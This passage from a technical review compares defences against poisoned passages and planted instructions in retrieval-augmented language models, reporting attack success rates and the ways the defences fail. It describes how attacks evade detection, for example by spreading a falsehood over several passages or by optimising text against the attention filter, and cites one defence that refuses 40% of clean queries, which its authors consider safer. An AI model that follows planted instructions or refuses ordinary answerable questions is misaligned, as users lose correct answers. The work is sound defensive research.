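|---|---|---|---|
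| Mistral 7B | 51.0 / 59.0 / 40.0 | 16.6 / 45.5 / 50.2 | 72.0 / 23.0 / 11.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0 / 43.0 / 27.0 | 9.1 / 38.5 / 30.5 | 77.9 / 22.5 / 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 / 44.6 / 45.0 | 15.5 / 43.5 / 39.9 | 68.6 / 16.6 / 11.2 |

On clean sets, the keyword version was more accurate than the undefended system, by 8 points with Mistral and 7 points with Llama 2. With 100 questions, these gains could be due to chance, but they would be surprising if the method failed. Under attack, the keyword version was more accurate than every version of the AV Filter in four of the six tests.

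This may be because the method lets the model answer from memory. If every passage alone produces "I don't know", the method discards them all. HotpotQA asks about facts in Wikipedia, which was probably in language models' training data, so the model may answer as well from memory as from ten confusing passages. Answering from memory would not help with questions about recent news or a company's private files.

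But isolation has a weakness on these questions. The keyword version's mean ASR was 20.7% on HotpotQA, compared with 7.5% on NQ, which uses the same Wikipedia corpus. This is probably because the method uses all the keywords when none appears in enough replies. If nine clean passages produce "I don't know" and the planted one produces the target answer, the target is the only keyword, so the method passes it to the model even though it appears in just one reply.

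Choudhary and colleagues report that the AV Filter has a lower attack success rate than the keyword version in all six HotpotQA tests. This holds when the filter counts only the top five tokens, but when it counts all tokens, the setting that preserved clean accuracy on Wikipedia passages, its rate is lower in only three of the six.

HODOR, a simpler form of isolation that takes a majority vote over the answers from single passages, does lose accuracy on such questions. Zhang and colleagues found a marked drop on clean HotpotQA sets. A vote can't combine a director's name from one answer with a birthplace from another, whereas the keyword version can at least pass both to the model for the final answer.

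### Using both defences

The AV Filter only removes passages, so an operator can run it before another defence. Choudhary and colleagues first filtered the retrieved set and then applied the keyword version to what remained. They tested Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-4o on three question sets, with these averages under attack:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword version | 56.3% | 7.5% |
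| AV Filter | 60.9% | 5.9% |
| Both | 58.7% | 1.2% |

The combination reduced the mean ASR to 1.22% and had a lower ASR than the keyword version in all 18 tests. This improvement is plausible because the two methods fail for different reasons. An attack has to avoid the attention threshold and then get its keyword into the final answer from a single reply.

Choudhary and colleagues state that the combination also had higher robust accuracy than the keyword version in all 18 tests, but it was higher in 14 and equal in four. More importantly, the combination was less accurate on average than the AV Filter alone, because the model still has to answer from isolated passages. For Mistral with planted instructions on multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 79% with the AV Filter alone and 58% with the combination.

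The gain for GPT-4o is also uncertain. The keyword version's ASR for this model is between 6% and 17% in this comparison, but between 1.2% and 4.4% in the main results for the same attacks and question sets. The combination's ASR of 0% to 2% is lower than either, so it probably helps, but the improvement may be much smaller than the table shows. Choudhary and colleagues don't report the combination's clean accuracy, which would matter more than a further drop in ASR to an operator who sees few attacks.

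### Comparing the passages with one another

When an attacker plants several passages with the same false answer, the passages resemble each other, which provides another signal. RAGDefender uses this similarity to filter the retrieved passages before the language model runs. It estimates how many are planted, computes the similarity of every pair, and ranks the passages by how often they occur in the most similar pairs. It then removes the estimated number from the top of the ranking.

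In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that planted passages were closer to each other than to the clean ones in 896 of 900 cases. Their defence retrieves ten passages, clusters them by meaning, and removes the most suspicious cluster. The suspicion score is the product of the cluster's similarity to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness. With five planted PoisonedRAG passages per question, the mean attack success rate over six language models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on NQ and 8.0% on MS MARCO.

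In this test, planted passages could make up half the retrieved set, which violates the AV Filter's assumptions. GuardRAG, by contrast, removes only clusters of at least three passages, so it would normally leave a single planted passage in place. As the number of planted passages grows, their similarity becomes clearer and attention becomes less concentrated, so clustering is better suited to sets with many planted passages and attention to sets with few.

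A consistency check can also compare passages. Zhang and colleagues describe a defence that uses a model to look for contradictions between passages, then keeps the largest group without any. In their tests, they call it MIS, for maximum independent set, the mathematical name for such a group. It should remove one passage that gives the number as 3 if several others give 5. But if two planted passages agree on the wrong number and only one clean passage gives the right one, the largest consistent group contains the planted pair. Passages that mention no number don't help, because they contradict neither side.

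### An outside test with two planted passages

In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang and colleagues compared the AV Filter with four other filters. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, planted two passages per question, and retrieved ten. The table gives the ASR in per cent for existing attacks on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. HijackRAG combines a copy of the question with a prompt written to override the model's behaviour. The RAGForensics defence uses a language model to check each passage and removes those the model classifies as harmful.

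| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | HijackRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 / 76.2 / 51.3 | 55.3 / 80.0 / 38.3 | 42.0 / 49.2 / 41.0 |
| AV Filter | 16.7 / 49.0 / 36.7 | 9.2 / 13.6 / 20.4 | 11.3 / 15.8 / 13.0 |
| FilterRAG | 3.4 / 11.6 / 37.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 / 8.2 | 23.3 / 32.0 / 21.0 |
| MIS | 20.1 / 65.0 / 49.6 | 31.0 / 41.9 / 16.9 | 32.0 / 32.0 / 21.0 |
| RAGForensics | 9.2 / 13.4 / 8.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 3.3 | 9.6 / 14.4 / 10.0 |
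| RAGDefender | 1.0 / 13.0 / 7.0 | 20.1 / 20.3 / 14.1 | 16.7 / 22.0 / 25.0 |

The attention-based AV Filter was weak against PoisonedRAG. It lowered the attack success rate on NQ from 32.3% to 16.7%, but on HotpotQA nearly two thirds of the successful attacks still worked. RAGDefender lowered the rate to 1.0% on NQ and 13.0% on HotpotQA. The AV Filter did better against attacks that give the model instructions. Its attack success rate was lower than RAGDefender's for HijackRAG on all three question sets and for planted instructions on two of them.

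Zhang and colleagues report a bypass rate of 51.6% for PoisonedRAG on NQ, which is the share of originally successful attacks that still succeed with the AV Filter in place.

Zhang and colleagues' results for the AV Filter against PoisonedRAG are far worse than those of Choudhary and colleagues. In Choudhary and colleagues' HotpotQA test with Wikipedia passages, the filter reduced the attack success rate on Mistral from 75.0% to 13.6%. It stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded, compared with about one third in Zhang and colleagues' test, where the undefended rate was almost the same.

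The number of planted passages is probably one reason. If two passages share the extra attention equally, each needs a share of

10 + √(26.2 × 8/2) ≈ 20.2%

to reach the AV Filter's usual threshold. Together they could have about 40% of the attention without triggering it, whereas a single passage would reach the threshold at 25.4%. Even when the filter removes one of the two, the other still contains the complete false answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the filter as repeating until the variance is low enough, so it could in principle remove both, but the variance may fall below the threshold after the first removal.

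The source of the attention weights also differs. Gemini is a closed model, so the weights must have come from another model. This approach worked well when Mistral's attention weights were used to protect GPT-4o, but the choice of substitute model could matter.

The planted texts may differ too. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text within each PoisonedRAG passage, which may have made their passages easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG as adding the question to the passage. This could increase the attention the passage receives, but it also adds the words that FilterRAG counts.

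The test is limited as a ranking of defences because it measures how many attacks succeed but not how many questions the filtered system answers correctly. A filter that deletes half the passages could therefore score very well. RAGForensics has the lowest mean ASR, but it needs a language model to judge every passage. Zhang and colleagues ran these defences to show that a new attack gets past them, so they had little reason to find the best settings for each one.

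RAGDefender's advantage also depends on the number of planted passages. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tested it with Llama 8B on HotpotQA. When one of five passages was planted, the ASR was 70% with RAGDefender and 68% without it, and accuracy fell from 15% to 10%. When two of five were planted, RAGDefender reduced the ASR from 77% to 32%. This difference is expected from the method's design, because a single planted passage has no other planted passage to resemble. Oddly, RAGDefender also worked well with one planted passage among ten, reducing the ASR from 66% to 25%.

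### Using the model's internal activations

RevPRAG examines the internals of the language model, as the AV Filter does, but it uses activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Zhang and colleagues describe it as monitoring abnormal shifts in their patterns. A classifier can learn which patterns accompany a poisoned answer.

Activations contain information that attention weights don't. A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight, and activations reflect both. They also reflect information the model learned in training, so they might show a conflict between that information and a planted claim.

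Detecting corruption from activations requires labelled examples and a new classifier for each model, since a given activation in Llama has no counterpart in Mistral. The activations also reflect the model's state after it has combined the passages, so they don't directly show which passage to remove. NPAS scores every passage and needs no examples of attacks. Both methods require access to the internals of the model or of a stand-in model.

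### Changing attention instead of reading it

Other defences change the attention weights to reduce the effect of a corrupted passage. CrAM (Credibility-aware Attention Modification) gives each passage a credibility score and multiplies the attention to its tokens by that score. It does this only in the heads that most affect the answer, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again.

In the earlier three-token example, the head's weights were 0.24 for "five", 0.67 for the planted "3" and 0.09 for "towers". Suppose the planted passage has a credibility of 0.1 and the other text has a credibility of 1. Multiplying each weight by its credibility gives 0.24, 0.067 and 0.09. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.23, so the head now draws mainly on the true number.

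If a clean passage gets a mistakenly low credibility score, CrAM reduces its influence but doesn't delete it. But the scores must come from somewhere else, such as another language model or a rating of the source. CrAM therefore solves a different problem from the AV Filter, since it limits the effect of passages already identified as doubtful. A convincing falsehood with a high credibility score would pass unchanged.

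Sparse Document Attention, the defence that Dekel and colleagues propose, requires no credibility scores. In an ordinary language model, the tokens of a passage can attend to all earlier passages. Sparse Document Attention blocks this. A token at position r may attend to an earlier token at position c, or to itself, only if

- c belongs to the operator's instruction,
- r belongs to the question or the answer, or
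- r and c belong to the same passage.

The model therefore processes each passage independently of the others, but can still use all of them when it writes the answer. This isolates passages less strictly than Certified Robust RAG does. It takes a single run and lets the answer combine facts from several passages.

Dekel and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and NQ for Llama 8B with ten passages.

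| Defence | One planted | Two planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 / 41 / 36 | 77 / 55 / 47 | 82 / 66 / 55 |
| RAGDefender | 25 / 22 / 18 | 28 / 24 / 19 | 38 / 26 / 20 |
| Sparse Document Attention | 28 / 11 / 10 | 50 / 27 / 24 | 67 / 49 / 43 |
| Both | 14 / 11 / 6 | 19 / 14 / 12 | 26 / 18 / 14 |

With one planted passage, Sparse Document Attention also raised accuracy, from 18% to 26% on HotpotQA, 57% to 74% on TriviaQA and 35% to 37% on NQ. On NQ, ASR fell by 26 points but accuracy rose by only 2, so most of the answers that no longer matched the attacker's target were still wrong. With two or three planted passages, RAGDefender alone had a lower ASR and higher accuracy than Sparse Document Attention in every case. Using both defences reduced the ASR further but sometimes lowered accuracy by a few points.

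Dekel and colleagues attribute the benefit of processing passages separately to preventing harmful interactions between them. When a clean passage follows a planted one, its tokens can take in part of the false claim before the model starts to answer. They found that the correct answer was less likely when the model used clean passages processed in the ordinary way than when it used passages processed separately.

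However, this can't fully explain the single-passage results. In those tests, the planted passage came after the clean passages, closest to the question. Tokens attend only to earlier text, so the planted passage could not have influenced the clean ones. It could take information from them, and blocking that may have made it less persuasive. Dekel and colleagues report similar results with the planted passage at the beginning or in a random position, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one direction of influence.

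The defence lowered accuracy on clean sets, presumably because the model had learned to process text without these gaps. A short period of additional training more than restored it. An operator therefore needs control over the model's attention, and probably its training, so the defence can't be used with closed models available only through a company's interface.

The comparison did not include the AV Filter, but the filter could be combined with Sparse Document Attention. The answer's tokens can still attend to every passage, so a defender could compute NPAS as usual. The scores might be easier to interpret, because a token in one passage could no longer carry information from another. But Sparse Document Attention may also make a planted passage less influential, which would weaken the filter's signal.

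## When does the attention signal fail?

Attention variance can reveal a corrupted retrieved set only under conditions that an operator often can't check. Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions behind their filter:

- The attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved passages.
- The clean passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The defender can obtain attention weights, either from the model itself or from an open stand-in.
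- The attack aims to change the content of the answer, using passages with words that state or strongly imply the target.

The signal fails in a different way depending on which of these four conditions is false. It can also fail when all four are true, because the variance may fall below the threshold well before the attacker controls half of the passages.

### Several corrupted passages

Suppose m of ten passages are planted and together draw S percent of the attention, with equal shares within each group. The earlier formula for several outliers then becomes

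Var = (S − 10m)² / (m(10 − m)).

The table gives the variance under two assumptions. In the second column, the planted passages together draw 60% of the attention, however many there are. In the third, each planted passage draws four times as much attention as a clean one. The last column gives the planted passages' combined share of attention at which the variance reaches the AV Filter's threshold of 26.2. All these figures come from simple arithmetic, not measurements.

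| Planted passages | Variance, 60% together | Variance, each at four times a clean passage | Combined share needed to reach 26.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 278 | 48 | 25.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 56 | 40.5% |
| 3 | 43 | 52 | 53.5% |
| 4 | 17 | 45 | 65.1% |

If the combined share stays at 60%, the variance is still above the threshold with three planted passages but below it with four. This difference matters more than the variances suggest because the filter checks the variance again after each removal. With three planted passages and a limit of three removals, the filter removes one, which gives the other two larger shares of the remaining attention. If nothing else changes, the variance rises from 43 to 55 and then to 62, so the filter removes all three. With four planted passages, it stops at the first check and removes none.

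In the third column, every planted passage keeps its advantage over the clean ones and the variance stays well above the threshold, so this failure isn't inevitable. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the attention heads. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on the target answer, extra copies can only split that attention. If a head attends more evenly, each extra copy can take attention from the clean passages.

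When Choudhary and colleagues raised the corruption fraction ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on multiple-choice questions, the attack success rate rose. At ε = 0.4, PoisonedRAG passages succeeded for 32.67% of the questions despite the filter, compared with a mean of about 8% in their main tests with one planted passage. They call the filter "reasonably effective" at the higher fraction, which is generous given that success rate. The result is also rather imprecise because it comes from one random seed and 100 questions per model.

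Larger attacks also weaken other defences. When Jiao and colleagues increased the planted passages from three to five out of ten, several of the defences they compared became much less effective, while their own clustering method kept the attack success rate low.

A higher variance would not solve the problem once planted passages are the majority. Choudhary and colleagues point out that every defence relying on agreement among the passages has this limit, and suggest combining their filter with a retriever that makes it harder for planted passages to become the majority.

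### Scoring random subsets

*AttnTrace*, the method that Wang and colleagues published in August 2025 for tracing a wrong answer to its source, includes a remedy for divided attention. It scores the texts in small random groups, where texts that make the same claim compete less often. With the standard settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 40% of the retrieved texts at random.
2. Give the model this subset together with the wrong answer, and score each text by the average attention on its five most attended tokens.
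3. Repeat this 30 times with new subsets, and average the scores.
4. Return the five texts with the highest averages.

If five of 50 texts are planted, each planted text in the full set competes with four others that support the same answer. In a random subset of 20 that includes it, it competes with about 1.6 others on average, and in 13% of such subsets it is the only planted text.

The averaging has a small flaw. With B subsets, the final score of text t is

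score(t) = (1/B) Σ_b e_b(t),

where e_b(t) is its score in subset b, or zero if the subset doesn't contain it. Because the sum is divided by all 30 subsets, a text that appears in 15 of them gets a score 50% higher than an equally attended text that appears in ten. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this source of noise.

Wang and colleagues support the use of subsets with an upper limit on attention weights. For m tokens that lead the model to the same answer, the largest weight a_max that one head can give to any of them satisfies

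a_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp(−c)), with c = ‖q‖ · √(2mλ/d).

Here q is the vector that represents the current answer position when the head computes match scores, ‖q‖ is its length, and d is the number of entries in it. λ measures how much the corresponding vectors of the m tokens differ. If they are identical, λ and c are zero, which gives the earlier limit of 1/m, or 20% for five tokens. The limit for five tokens rises to 40% when c = 1 and to 83% when c = 3, and a limit of 83% hardly restricts the head. The result therefore explains divided attention only when the tokens' vectors are very similar.

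Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this similarity. For one HotpotQA question with ten PoisonedRAG passages, the vectors of the passages' final tokens clustered in the model's fifth layer. One question is a small sample, but they also found that the highest attention weight falls as the number of planted texts grows, which also suggests this similarity.

They then compared AttnTrace with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, planting five PoisonedRAG texts and retrieving 50 texts for each question. Each cell shows the precision, then the average time per answer in seconds.

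| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.87 / 0.8 | 0.75 / 0.8 | 0.84 / 0.7 |
| Learned weighting of heads | 0.66 / 1.7 | 0.66 / 1.5 | 0.60 / 1.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 / 144.2 | 0.80 / 135.3 | 0.78 / 96.4 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96 / 8.5 | 0.95 / 8.1 | 0.89 / 5.8 |

On HotpotQA, AttnTrace was about 17 times as fast as TracLLM. Recall equals precision on HotpotQA because the attacker plants five texts and each method picks five. The plain average of attention took less than a second and did nearly as well as TracLLM on HotpotQA and better on MS MARCO.

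Cohen-Wang and colleagues' learned weighting did worse than the plain average on all three question sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads may vary from task to task. A defender who trains a detector on selected heads therefore risks losing accuracy when the questions change.

AttnTrace starts from an answer already known to be wrong, so it doesn't detect corruption on its own. Given a clean retrieved set, it would still return five texts, all of them clean. Wang and colleagues show that its scores separate planted texts from clean ones better than the plain average does, but they don't test whether any threshold on these scores could distinguish a corrupted set from a clean one.

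A separate detector, such as DataSentinel, can flag planted instructions. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, DataSentinel flagged every clean long text. When it received only the three texts that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false positive rate fell to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on their type. This combination wouldn't help against a fluent falsehood, which contains no instruction to detect.

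### An honest passage can look like an attack

Suppose builders have just finished the sixth central tower of the Sagrada Família. One retrieved passage reports this, while nine older passages still give the number as five. The new passage is correct, but it contradicts the others, as a planted passage would.

If the model follows the new passage, that passage might draw 28% of the attention and the others 8% each. This is enough for the filter to remove the new passage, so the model answers five. If the model follows the older passages instead, the attention may be fairly even, so the filter removes nothing and the model still answers five. The filter therefore changes the answer only when the model would have been right without it.

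The filter works only if the clean passages agree, so it can fail when one of them contains a new fact that the others lack. This is a serious problem for RAG because a new fact may first appear in a single passage. If one query in 100 had such a passage, one in 1,000 had a planted passage, and the filter removed both kinds equally often, it would remove ten genuine updates for every planted passage.

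*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) classifies disagreements between retrieved sources and treats outdated information and misinformation as separate types. It combines the two in part of its evaluation because both require the model to select the correct response. A filter, however, should keep a lone passage that contains an update and remove a lone passage that contains a falsehood. Attention weights don't distinguish between them, so the defender needs other information, such as a reliable publication date or the source's reputation. The date has to come from outside the passage's text, because an attacker can write "latest update" in a false passage.

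More direct measures of influence have the same weakness. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, propose a defence that extracts individual claims from the passages and gives each one a risk score:

R = I · (1 − S),

where I is the claim's influence on the answer and S is the share of related claims from other sources that agree with it. The system rejects a claim when R exceeds 0.65. If the sixth tower has an influence of 0.8 and no support, its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8, and the system rejects it.

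In tests on five question sets, this defence reduced the mean attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, but it declined to answer 40% of the clean queries. Yu and colleagues consider refusal safer than a wrong answer. They don't report how many refusals involved a correct claim that appeared in only one source, which would show how common correct outliers are.

A correct answer can also have little support even when no passage contradicts it. An obscure fact may appear in only one of ten passages, while the other nine cover the same subject without mentioning it. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this one passage may attract so much attention that the filter removes it. If there is also one planted passage, the evidence is split one to one, and they accept that no defence can determine which passage is correct without an outside source of truth.

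Removing the wrong passage can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Dahal and Xiong looked for this by comparing the answers to each question with and without a defence, on both clean and poisoned sets. On HotpotQA and NQ, they found that existing defences prevented some target answers but introduced others. A fall in the overall attack success rate (ASR) can hide these new errors because it reflects only the net change.

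### Questions that need several passages

Some questions can only be answered by combining two passages. In their work on TracLLM, Wang and colleagues give the example of whether Alice is taller than Charlie, when one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. A model that reasons correctly should rely on both passages and largely ignore the rest.

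Suppose these two passages draw 30% of the attention each, and the other eight draw 5% each. The variance is 100, far above the threshold, although nothing is wrong. The same shares could come from several other situations, and the effect of removing the most attended passage is different in each:

| The two most attended passages | Result of removing one |
|---|---|
| Two clean passages that each supply one step | The model loses a necessary fact |
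| Two clean passages that each state the right answer | One source for the right answer remains |
| One clean passage with the answer and one planted | The right answer or the falsehood remains, depending on which drew more attention |
| Two planted passages with the same falsehood | One source for the falsehood remains |

No threshold on the variance can separate these cases, because the variance is the same in all of them. A second round of filtering would remove the other passage too. This would stop an attack with two planted passages, but it would also remove both facts needed to compare Alice and Charlie.

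The measured loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to multi-step reasoning. With Wikipedia passages and the top five tokens counted, the filter reduced Mistral's and Llama 2's clean accuracy more on NQ, where one passage is usually enough, than on HotpotQA. The filter therefore seems to do at least as much harm when an answer depends on a single passage as when it needs two.

### No access to the attention weights

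For closed models, Choudhary and colleagues assume that an open stand-in is sufficient, based on their tests with Mistral and GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B to trace the wrong answers of six closed models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 3.5. With three planted texts per question, it found 87% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the attack. For GPT-5 on NQ, removing the five texts AttnTrace selected lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 4%, the same rate as without an attack.

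These results suggest that a small proxy model can find the text that a much larger model's answer was based on, if the proxy processes that answer. They are weaker evidence for a filter that runs before the larger model answers, because the proxy then has to write its own answer.

The stand-in model also needs the retrieved passages. A company that runs its own retrieval has them, but a service that searches the web and returns only a finished answer may not disclose all the text it gave its model. An outside defender then can't calculate a passage's share of the attention with any model.

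### Attacks on something other than the answer

The filter looks for a passage whose words closely match the answer. Choudhary and colleagues say its effectiveness has not been explored against attacks with other aims, such as changing the style of a reply or extracting private data.

The attention signal is probably weaker when a planted instruction influences the reply without supplying most of its content. If the instruction makes the model hostile towards a product, the clean passages may still supply most of the facts and words, and the instruction could affect every sentence slightly without drawing much attention at any one token. In an attack on private data, the model may copy an address from a clean passage, which could then draw more attention than the instruction that caused the leak. The filter would then remove the address, preventing this leak but leaving the planted instruction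 in the prompt.

However, attention can reveal some attacks that don't aim to make the model state a false fact. Wang and colleagues tested jamming attacks, in which planted texts make the model refuse to answer. Two versions caused refusals for 56% and 32% of the questions. AttnTrace found all the planted texts in both, and removing the texts it selected lowered both rates to zero.

In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to divide the roughly 18,000-word paper into 100-word segments and rank the one containing the instruction first. This single example shows that attention can sometimes expose an attempt to manipulate a model's judgement of a long text. As before, the defender already had an answer to investigate, whereas an ordinary reader might have no reason to suspect a favourable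 review.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Most published results come from attacks that were not designed around attention. Choudhary and colleagues also tested corrupted passages optimised to evade their filter, with two versions of the attack, on Llama 2 and Mistral and three question sets. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent with the filter in place, for the two versions in turn.

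| Model | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 / 35 | 30 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 25 / 20 | 25 / 15 | 35 / 25 |

The mean success rate is 22% and the highest is 35%, but each individual rate comes from only 20 questions. The exact 95% confidence interval is 15% to 59% for the highest rate (seven successes) and 1% to 32% for the lowest rate, 10%. These intervals overlap widely, so the table can't show which model or question set is more vulnerable. The overall mean is more precise. Its standard error would be about 3 percentage points if all 240 results were independent, but it is probably larger because the same questions recur across the models and attacks.

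It is unclear from the published figures whether these rates remain below those of the undefended system, as Choudhary and colleagues state. For Mistral on NQ, the optimised passages succeeded for 35% of the questions despite the filter, while ordinary PoisonedRAG passages succeeded for 9.2% without it. But the 35% comes from 20 questions that favour those on which earlier attacks had worked, so the undefended rate for them would probably be much higher than 9.2%. The fairest comparison would test these same questions with and without the filter.

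The attacks also did harm when they failed to produce the target answer. Across the 12 tests, the models answered only 35% of the questions correctly, and about 43% of the answers were neither correct nor the target. Some of these errors may have occurred because the selected questions were difficult.

Computing time is the main practical obstacle for such an attacker. The attack took an average of 6,233 to 18,617 seconds per question, up to about five hours, on one graphics processor. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 1,000 times as long as PoisonedRAG takes. The attacker also needs access to the model and to the exact clean passages that the system will retrieve. These requirements make attacks on thousands of questions unlikely, but five hours is not much for someone who wants to change the answer to one valuable question. Obtaining the exact passages may be harder,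 especially when search results change from day to day.

Wang and colleagues had better results against informed attackers, although their task was easier. AttnTrace only has to rank the planted text above the clean ones, whereas the AV Filter also has to decide whether an attack has taken place. The researchers optimised a single planted text against AttnTrace on NQ. These attacks still produced the target answer in at least 94% of cases, but AttnTrace ranked the planted text first every time. Removing that text lowered the ASR to 2%, the rate without an attack.

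### Do influence and stealth have to trade off?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the conflict between effectiveness and stealth is fundamental, because an attacker who reduces a planted passage's influence also makes the attack less likely to work.

The argument is strongest when only one passage is planted and several clean passages support the right answer. Removing the planted passage would then restore that answer, so its influence must be large. The results against informed attackers fit this view, since lowering the attention variance took a lot of computation and most attempts failed. Even so, up to 35% succeeded, so an attack can work even when the attention signal is weak.

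The argument is weaker when several passages support the same falsehood, because together they can have a large influence without any one of them standing out. For example, if the probability of the target answer is 0.90 with two planted passages, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither, removing both lowers the probability by 0.80, but removing just one lowers it by only 0.02. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on HotpotQA with five planted texts, the method that leaves out one text at a time had a precision of only 0.27. Yu and colleagues' risk scores were also less effective when planted documents corroborated each other, and their audit let through 70.3% of these attacks.

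Zhang and colleagues found that attacks spreading a false claim over several passages still succeeded 72.3% of the time on NQ with the AV Filter, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. This is strong evidence against a general trade-off between attack success and low attention variance, but such attacks may still leave traces in the attention weights. In a separate test with instructions split into four pieces, Wang and colleagues recovered 77% to 87% of the malicious texts by selecting five texts per answer. They already knew which answers were bad, but the result suggests that the weights can contain information that the variance doesn't capture.

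Unusual influence would not prove an attack even if every successful attack required it. A passage with a legitimate update has unusual influence, and so does the only passage that answers an obscure question. An attacker therefore only needs to make a planted passage resemble the clean passages that sometimes dominate an answer, rather than the average clean passage. On NQ, the filter already removes a passage from 36% of clean sets.

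Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attack could have an influence that is too hard to compute in practice. Their definition of stealth considers only efficient defenders, so such an attack would count as stealthy however strongly it affected the answer. Testing every combination of ten passages would take 1,024 runs of the model, which is slow but possible. Fifty passages have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so a defender would have to rely on shortcuts such as attention or random subsets.
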